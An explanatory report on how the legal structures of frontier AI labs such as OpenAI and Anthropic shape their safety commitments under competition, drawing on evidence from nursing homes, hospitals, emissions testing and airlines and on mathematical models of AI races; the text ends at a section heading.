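# How the governance of frontier AI labs affects their safety commitments under competition

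## The labs, their legal forms and their safety promises

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The leading American labs in December 2026 are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. All five have made safety commitments, meaning promises to test, protect, delay, disclose or spend for the sake of safety. Many appear in a lab's safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what the lab will do if it finds them.

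The labs made most of these promises voluntarily, so whether they keep them depends largely on who runs each lab and who can overrule those people. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave part of that power to people whose job is to serve a public mission. Google DeepMind and the labs at Meta and xAI are part of ordinary commercial companies. Scholars and the labs disagree about whether this difference affects which promises a lab makes and keeps, and about how much competition weakens the promises regardless of a lab's legal form.

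### Legal forms and control

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and only shareholders can remove the directors or sue them. When Anthropic explained its own structure in 2023, it noted that all these powers push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. Each of the unusual legal forms changes at least one of these powers.

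OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, a legal form that has no shareholders. Under the non-distribution constraint, a charity may not pay its surplus to owners or managers. OpenAI's directors choose their own successors, so no investor can vote them out. State attorneys general supervise charities. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI restates that office's role under state law of protecting charitable assets and seeing that charities keep to their founding documents. Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, has a similar officer. Members of the public, whom the charity exists to benefit, generally cannot sue, so enforcement depends on these two state offices. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, argued that attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account.

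OpenAI used a capped-profit company to raise more money than donors would give. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary, kept control of it, and limited what investors could earn. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the investment, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the charity. As the advocacy group Not For Private Gain has stressed, the subsidiary's duty to put the mission before profit came from a contract, its operating agreement. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, and none of the five labs uses the form today.

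OpenAI and Anthropic are now both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that neither the statute nor any court has specified how directors should weigh these when they conflict. In practice, the form lets directors give up profit for the public's sake but does little to make them do so. OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute because the attorneys general insisted on a clause that requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. OpenAI's directors therefore have different duties from Anthropic's, even though both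 companies are PBCs.

Shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for getting the balance wrong, but customers, employees and the public cannot. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the shareholders who sue to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the charity's 26% stake at about $130 billion as of October 2025, so a 2% stake would be worth about $10 billion. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which about 22,500 shares would meet the $2 million threshold. Many more people can now sue Anthropic's directors than could before the listing. They would still face a hard case, since Delaware courts defer to directors who make informed decisions without a conflict of interest.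 As investors, they would also have at least as much reason to complain about too much caution as about too little.

Anthropic's founders thought PBC status was too weak on its own, so they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It could elect one of five directors at first, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and it can now elect four of seven. The directors still run the company under the ordinary PBC duties, but a majority of them now need the trust's support to keep their seats.

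A lab can also be a subsidiary or division of a larger commercial company. The parent picks the lab's managers, sets its budget and can reorganise or close it, so the lab's safety promises depend largely on the parent's willingness to honour them.

Founders often control such parents through extra votes. In a dual-class company, the public buys shares with few votes or none, while the founders keep shares with many. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic's version, described in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before its listing, is a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of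 the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg adds that it lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

Control of the five labs in December 2026 looks like this:

| Lab | Legal form | Who appoints and removes the board | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints every director and can remove any of them. Two-thirds of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in twelve months | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, through the Foundation and their 2025 agreements; shareholders with 2% of the stock |
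| Anthropic | Listed Delaware PBC with a trust and a founders' share | The trust elects and removes four of seven directors. The general shareholder vote, 50.1% of it in the founders' hands, elects three | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million of stock; the company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Nobody: Alphabet has no binding public mission |
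| Meta | Division of a listed company | Meta's shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Nobody, for the same reason |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders. Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Nobody, for the same reason |

The removal rule for OpenAI comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers on how it is enforced. Their account predates the listing.

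The table makes the two groups look more different than they are. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company also have a safety duty of sorts. They must maintain systems to monitor risks that are "mission-critical" (Gadinis, 2026) to the business, and a board that makes no attempt to do so breaches its duty of loyalty. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk could each spend heavily on safety even if every other shareholder objected, but neither company has a mission that a charity, trustee or attorney general could use to require it.

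Choosing a board is also different from deciding whether to release a model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, though a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit statement in Anthropic's prospectus of who makes the final decision about a dangerous model.

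### What a promise is worth

Safety commitments differ in who could notice a breach and in what the breach would cost.

The most important safety promises are conditions on training or release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack. Outsiders can see that a lab has released a model, but they rarely see the test results, and they can't see a training run unless the lab announces it. The lab is therefore usually the only party that can tell whether it met its own condition. For a long time, a lab that broke its promise risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, now allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its published framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of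 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue.

A lab can also choose which document legally binds it. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that it omits the promise to stop development. If that reading is right, breaking the older promise would mainly damage OpenAI's reputation.

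Spending pledges may be easier to verify because payments leave records, but only if the pledge states an amount and a date. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to technical work on "AI resilience", but when Not For Private Gain reviewed the pledge in November 2025, the Foundation had not said when it would pay, so no one could tell whether it was late. Promises of staff or computing time are even harder to check, because an outsider would need to know both how much went to safety and how much the lab had in total.

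OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. Anyone can notice a missing report, and failing to publish one could have legal consequences, since disputes under the agreement go to a San Francisco court. Readers cannot easily spot omissions within a report, however, and the agreement leaves most of the contents to OpenAI.

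Outside reviewers can check a lab's evidence, but they see only what the lab chooses to show them. Small changes in wording can weaken a lab's commitment to this review. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's older framework commits it to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". If no contract or statute protects a reviewer's access, a lab that withdraws it risks little more than bad publicity.

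Some promises also depend on what other labs do. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's filing, the company will host embedded evaluators regardless of what other labs do, but will carry out the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. Pacing means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Hosting evaluators is somewhat inconvenient for a lab, but slowing down alone could lose it customers and its place at the frontier.

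### Two causal claims

Some people claim that the same lab, with the same leaders and rivals, would make or keep different safety commitments if it had a different legal structure. The effect would not necessarily favour mission-controlled labs. Fried and Reiter use the word "guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They say the usual worry is that guardians will do too little, because the lab keeps needing investors' money. They add that guardians may also do too much and defeat their purpose, as they think OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

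The other claim is that a lab puts less effort into safety when rivals are close behind than it would with a comfortable lead. The worry is greatest in a race, where finishing first brings a large reward and each lab gains by moving faster than the others.

These claims interact and are easy to confuse. If a trust or a charity makes its lab turn down a dangerous but profitable product, Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" firms to rush in and take the business. Legal form would then have changed one lab's conduct but left the public about as exposed as before. Or competition might be so strong that every lab behaves alike, in which case legal form would seem not to matter, even though it would in a less competitive market.

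Ideally, a researcher would randomly assign legal forms to a few hundred labs, vary the number of rivals, and observe the results. But the United States has only five labs of this kind, each with different leaders. The unusual structures are even rarer. Fried and Reiter know of only three firms in which guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests could override the investors, and one of the three is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

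The labs' founders also chose their forms, at least in part. Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted", Fried said in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Founders who choose a trust to guard against reckless decisions would probably have been more cautious anyway. If Anthropic turned out to keep more of its promises than Meta, the trust might be the reason, or the founders' beliefs might explain both the trust and the conduct. But the link between beliefs and form is loose. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, left to found their own companies, neither of which has guardians.

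OpenAI comes closest to a case in which outsiders imposed the legal form. Its 2024 plan would have left the charity without control of the business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep the charity in control. Comparing its behaviour before and after cannot isolate the effect of the legal form, because OpenAI's forms and its market changed together. It created the capped-profit company in 2019 to take $1 billion from Microsoft, and it became a PBC partly because another investor, SoftBank, made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. Any later change in its behaviour could come from the new structure, from the new money, or from the competition that made the money necessary. Anthropic's listing has the same problem, because its founders gained their 50.1% of the vote in the transaction that brought the company about $117 billion, on Zinner's figures.

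Neither claim can be tested properly without some measure of safety effort, and the labs don't disclose most of their safety spending, tests and delays. Ellen Aprill, a charity-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, has said that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. That is about the most direct evidence available of a legal form changing a lab's conduct, and it became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter had to testify. OpenAI has not said which models the committee held up, or why.

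## Does ownership form affect quality? Theory and evidence from other industries

Thousands of hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis clinics are run as either for-profits or non-profits, so researchers can compare the two forms on a scale that will never be possible with AI labs. Economists have also studied how competition affects safety in hospitals, airlines and garages that test car exhausts. None of these businesses is much like a frontier lab, so the findings are useful for AI only to the extent that the reasons behind them also apply there.

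### Why a non-profit might cut fewer corners

The law professor Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Buyers of some services cannot tell whether they got what they paid for, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A woman who pays for her father's nursing home doesn't see how often the staff check on him at night, and she could hardly prove neglect in court. A for-profit owner can skimp on the care and keep the money saved. The non-distribution constraint forbids a non-profit's managers from keeping that money, so she has more reason to trust them.

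Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned this idea into a simple model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. Customers pay before the manager chooses the quality. Lower quality saves money but hurts the manager in other ways, such as through a worse reputation or a bad conscience. A for-profit owner takes the savings as income, while a non-profit manager can spend them only on perks within the organisation, such as better offices, free meals or longer holidays, and values a dollar of perks at less than a dollar of cash.

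Two equally conscientious managers can make different staffing decisions because their nursing homes have different legal forms. Suppose each could save $100,000 a year by dropping a night nurse, but would feel as bad about it as about losing $60,000. A manager who owns a for-profit home would gain $40,000 on balance and drop the nurse. A non-profit manager who would take the savings as perks, and values each dollar of perks at 40 cents, would get a benefit worth only $40,000. That is less than the $60,000 the guilt is equivalent to, so this manager would keep the nurse.

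In the full model, the manager can choose any level of quality, *q*, at a cost of *c*(*q*). For each unit withheld, the manager bears a penalty of *b* in guilt or lost reputation. A for-profit owner improves quality until *c*′(*q*) = *b*, beyond which one more unit would cost more than *b*. A non-profit manager values each dollar saved at only *d*, a number below one, and so stops where *d* × *c*′(*q*) = *b*. Because each extra unit of quality costs more than the last, the non-profit provides higher quality.

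Buyers who understand this will pay a non-profit more, so even a selfish founder may choose non-profit status if the higher price makes up for having to take the profits as perks. Founders of very profitable businesses will rarely choose it, because they would give up too much cash. The commitment also depends on the law preventing founders from converting the firm to a for-profit and keeping the money after customers or donors have paid. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts what a converted firm can do with the profits, although they noted some abuses.

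The argument applies less well to AI because the customer in the model both pays for the product and suffers if its quality is low, whereas many of the worst harms from AI would fall on other people. A firm that buys a coding assistant gains little from paying extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen. An AI founder therefore has less commercial reason to adopt a protective ownership form. A non-profit manager would still have less to gain from lowering quality, but this helps strangers only if the manager cares about them or fears damage to the lab's reputation.

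*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) attacks the theory more directly. Managers want leisure as well as money, and poor service takes less effort under either form. If dropping the night nurse also spared the non-profit manager $30,000 worth of recruiting and scheduling, the manager would have a reason to make the cut after all. The article concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and that buyers couldn't use the form as a signal anyway because bad providers can adopt it cheaply too. The point about effort is a good one, since the non-distribution constraint weakens only the financial temptation to cut quality. But weakening that temptation could still change some decisions, and how many is an empirical question.

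Customers' inability to judge quality can't be the whole explanation for non-profits, because non-profit foundations control Carlsberg and IKEA, whose customers can judge the beer and furniture. Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose can motivate managers and staff well enough to replace some of the monitoring that shareholders would do. Their opening example is Anthropic. If they are right, a lab's legal form could affect safety partly through the people it attracts, which would make the effect of legal form even harder to separate from the effect of the founders' beliefs.

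### How the protection can fail

The nursing-home example also shows that the protection can fail when cutting quality saves enough money. If dropping the nurse saved $200,000, the perks would be worth $80,000 to the non-profit manager, more than the $60,000 of guilt, so the manager would drop the nurse unless extra perks soon lost their appeal. An AI lab could gain far more than a nurse's salary by skipping a month of safety tests to release a model before a rival.

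Paying people in shares weakens the protection by giving them more to gain from cutting costs. If the non-profit manager held shares in a for-profit subsidiary, and therefore valued each dollar saved at 70 cents instead of 40, the original $100,000 cut would be worth $70,000 to the manager and would go ahead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) makes a similar argument. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make it more profitable by running it "dirty". Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Boards that want to keep control anticipate this and choose the dirty strategy themselves.

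OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect themselves from shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who have a large stake in a lab's future profits and whom it can't do without. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with a safety decision can complain or sell, but employees can leave together and a cloud provider can cut off the servers. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft both sided with Sam Altman when the board fired him in 2023.

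Labs paid in shares because they needed scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing, and young companies rarely have the cash for either. A lab could instead give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some of the risks could take decades to appear. It could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it met social goals, but few investors want them. Lack of cash has been a weaker reason to pay in shares since 2025, now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter. But labs still need capital, and employees who already hold shares still gain when the price rises.

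A board that no investor can remove may also have trouble resisting its own staff. In a separate essay on how non-profits govern themselves, Glaeser points out that their boards rarely answer to outsiders. Glaeser found signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches and ran them partly for their own benefit. All four kinds of institution still did their basic jobs reasonably well, which Glaeser attributed mainly to competition. An AI lab's elite workers are its researchers, who might push for more safety or for a higher share price. The board also relies on managers and staff for much of what it knows about the lab. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors were so far from daily work that they misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to Altman's removal.

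Tallarita (2023) argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that rivals can get round a lab's governance by hiring the people it constrains. Gatti (2024) explains in *What Corporate Governance for AI?* that Tallarita saw Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and key colleagues as a way of buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Lawyers could in theory write rules that prevented a lab from putting profit first, but investors would then prefer labs with looser rules. Tallarita also argues that contracts can't foresee everything, so corporate governance deals with surprises by giving someone the final say over the firm's assets. This is little help if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off.

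At Ben & Jerry's, mission guardians lost to an owner. Fried and Reiter recount that when Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's "social mission". In 2021 these directors announced that they would stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had helped bring about the opposite of what they wanted. We can't tell from one unusually political dispute how often guardians fail, but it does show that a right to decide may have little effect if someone else controls the assets.

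### Ownership and quality in health care

The evidence on nursing homes is the most extensive. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies, and *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. Non-profit homes had about 11% more staff or better-qualified staff, and their rate of pressure ulcers was about 9% lower. They also used fewer physical restraints, and inspectors found fewer violations, but those differences could be due to chance. All statistically significant results favoured non-profits in 40 of the studies, while all favoured for-profits in only three.

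The gap is clearest in staffing. This fits Hansmann's theory, because staff are a home's largest expense and relatives can't easily count the nurses on a night shift. Lower prices may explain part of the gap, though. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, examined all 10,168 German nursing homes. For-profit homes gave worse care in five of six categories but also charged about 10% less, so some families may have knowingly chosen a cheaper service.

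A more serious problem is that different kinds of people may enter for-profit and non-profit homes. Ronald and colleagues describe two American studies that used distance to address this. People tend to choose a home nearby, so someone who lives closer to a non-profit is more likely to enter one. If where people live is unrelated to how ill they are, this works a little like a lottery. Across almost 14,000 homes, both studies found that residents of for-profits went to hospital more often, and one also found that they had worse pain, mobility and daily functioning. These studies support a causal claim better than a simple comparison of averages does.

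Ronald and colleagues also report that homes in the United States and Sweden that converted to for-profit ownership got worse on some measures afterwards. Homes that became non-profits generally improved, but they had begun improving before they converted, so something other than legal form must explain part of the gain.

The strength of the profit motive may matter as much as the legal form. Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their share of American skilled nursing facilities rose from under 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied the records of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Homes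 owned by private equity took in healthier patients. After correcting for this, the researchers found that private equity ownership raised deaths by 11%.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, compared changes at each nursing home after private equity firms bought it with changes at other homes over the same period. It estimated a 10% increase in short-term deaths, or about 20,150 deaths over twelve years. According to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group, that version also found that patients became 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, perhaps as a substitute for nurses, while lease payments rose by 75% and interest payments more than quadrupled. Two decades earlier, Glaeser and Shleifer had cited a similar pattern in for-profit nursing homes, which used more sedatives as a cheap way to keep patients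 calm.

The gap is much smaller in hospitals. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) summarised existing reviews of health-care ownership. One pooled 14 American hospital studies and found that patients at for-profits were 2% more likely to die than comparable patients at non-profits (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). Another found that for-profits received 19% more for the same care, so lower prices can't explain their higher death rate. But a third found that the apparent effect on deaths changed with the data source, region and period. Herrera and colleagues had to discard six of the 15 reviews they found, and rated only one of the rest as fully reliable.

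Later hospital studies have mixed results. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profits considered their staffing levels unsafe, against 54% at non-profits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that a slightly smaller share of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, 6.26% against 6.53%, but a larger share had to return within 30 days.

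Dialysis clinics show how much the results of such comparisons can vary between studies. The review that Herrera and colleagues cite found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profits, but *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar risks at both kinds of clinic among patients who began treatment between 1998 and 2003. For-profit clinics did better on some standard measures, such as how well treatment cleared waste from the blood, but had fewer patients on the transplant waiting list. A clinic loses income when a patient gets a transplant and no longer needs dialysis, so this may be another case of owners neglecting what outsiders rarely check.

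Patients' earlier treatment can also create a false difference in quality between for-profit and non-profit providers. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, which covered about 400,000 dialysis patients, found that the hospital admission rate was about 5% lower at non-profit clinics than at for-profit ones. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for location, how long the owner had held the clinic, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. Data on specialist visits were available for only about 277,000 patients, so the change in the sample may partly explain why the difference disappeared. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes a cruder problem in older nursing-home research. An Illinois study found 3% fewer deaths at for-profit homes, but it counted only deaths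 inside the home, and for-profits were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

These studies make it fairly likely that profit-seeking owners provide somewhat worse care where relatives and inspectors can't easily observe it. They don't support the idea that non-profit status guarantees good care. The local mix of owners may matter too. Ronald and colleagues report that some non-profits start to put revenue ahead of quality where for-profits dominate, and that even for-profit homes tend to be better where public or non-profit homes dominate. A mission-controlled lab with mostly commercial rivals would be in a similar position to a non-profit home in a market dominated by for-profits.

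### When competition improves safety

Glaeser and Shleifer also pointed out that competition can protect buyers without any special legal form, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) provides some support for this from American hospitals. It studied older heart-attack patients whose treatment Medicare paid for at set prices. Because good hospitals attract patients and can come to dominate their area, high quality can itself reduce competition. To avoid this problem, the study measured competition using the hospitals that patients would be expected to choose given where they lived. In 1991, patients in the least competitive markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive ones.

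England tried hospital competition twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients. These buyers could see waiting times but knew little about death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals seem to have shifted effort from aspects of care that buyers couldn't see to shortening waiting times.

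In 2006 the government gave patients in England a choice of hospitals. By then it paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they could no longer attract patients by charging less. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had many hospitals within reach with areas where they had few. Death rates fell further where there was more competition, and spending did not rise. Critics such as the public health researcher Allyson Pollock objected that people having heart attacks don't shop around for a hospital. Defenders answer that heart-attack deaths indicate how well a hospital is run overall. The dispute leaves some doubt about whether competition saved lives and, if so, how.

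Competition can produce bad results even when prices are restricted, as vehicle-emissions testing shows. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, which restricted the price of a test. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the harm from a dirty exhaust falls mostly on other people. Competition led garages to be illegally lenient. Those with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

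Research on airlines deals more with financial pressure than with competition. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986) had found no clear relationship. After the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, competition increased sharply but accident rates kept falling. However, safety regulation stayed in place, and crashes are very hard to hide. A struggling airline may therefore cut back on safety even while a competitive industry becomes safer overall.

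### How far these results apply to frontier AI

Whether competition helps seems to depend heavily on what customers can see and whether they are the ones at risk. AI customers can easily judge a model's speed, ability and price, but not whether the lab rushed its tests for dangerous capabilities, and they may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. In these respects the market resembles those for English hospitals in the 1990s and New York's garages. Competition could still improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, since a bank would quickly leave a lab whose model leaked its data. It might therefore make a lab safer for its customers but more dangerous for everyone else.

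AI prices are not regulated, so a lab that spends less on safety can charge less than its rivals. A price control would remove that advantage, but the evidence from the garages suggests that labs might then compete by making their models more permissive.

Airlines also have much more to fear from an accident than AI labs do. Investigators can usually establish why a plane crashed, and the airline may then face lawsuits, higher insurance costs and frightened passengers. It would be harder to hold a lab responsible for a cyberattack if the attackers had used several companies' models, and the damage from the worst accidents could exceed anything a lab could pay. Aviation regulators also write detailed safety rules and can ground an airline that breaks them, whereas California's SB 53 mostly holds a lab to a framework that the lab wrote itself.

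The health-care results on ownership are also an imperfect guide to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nurses and managers at a non-profit hospital earn salaries and own no shares in it, while many people at these two labs would become richer if profits rose, so ownership form probably protects the public less in AI than in health care. But most hospital boards have no body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a product. Such a veto could protect the public even if everyone else at the lab wanted to go ahead, provided that the people who hold it learn of the danger in time and dare to use it.

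Tallarita thinks governments will have to do most of this work. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes Tallarita as writing that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the need for outside regulation of companies' use of AI. But New York's garages broke existing rules because the state could not watch every test. A law requiring labs to test their models would have the same weakness unless outsiders could check the results.

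## Mathematical models of a race between labs

Hospitals and garages win or lose customers a few at a time, but frontier labs may be in a race for a single large prize, in which one lab's accident could ruin them all. Economists and AI researchers have studied such races with mathematical models. The models help work out which assumptions lead labs to cut safety, and whether one lab can improve matters by itself. They can't measure how dangerous the real competition is, because researchers have to assume how much a lab gains by being first and how much danger speed adds.

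### Trading safety for a higher score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50% instead of 10%.

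A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, suggests that enmity is low when coming first brings little advantage, or when a disaster would damage the wider economy that the companies depend on.

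If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small *ε* improves its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, for a loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

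Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Safety rises when enmity is lower or when *μ* is higher, meaning that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

Teams choose differently when they know their rivals' capabilities. Suppose the most capable team leads the next by *Δ* and chooses a safety level of *s*. The follower could win by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e* and still win, because above that level the follower would rather take the risk and win. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. A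 team that didn't know its rival was so close would have no reason to lower its safety in this way.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

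There are two exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the biggest risks, so if skill matters enough, adding teams reduces the danger by making a weak winner less likely. And when both enmity and *μ* are low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

### Racing towards an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The firms have a fixed amount of resources to divide between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

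They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose that AGI would earn the winner $100 billion if it went well, but that there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe costing every firm $200 billion. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion, which is 60% of $100 billion minus 40% of $200 billion. But a firm that drops out while a rival carries on can expect to lose $80 billion, because the catastrophe would hit it too. Each firm is therefore better off winning than letting a rival win, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

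This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to keep up.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources may make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Policies that limit computing power could then do harm.

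### The price of a month's delay

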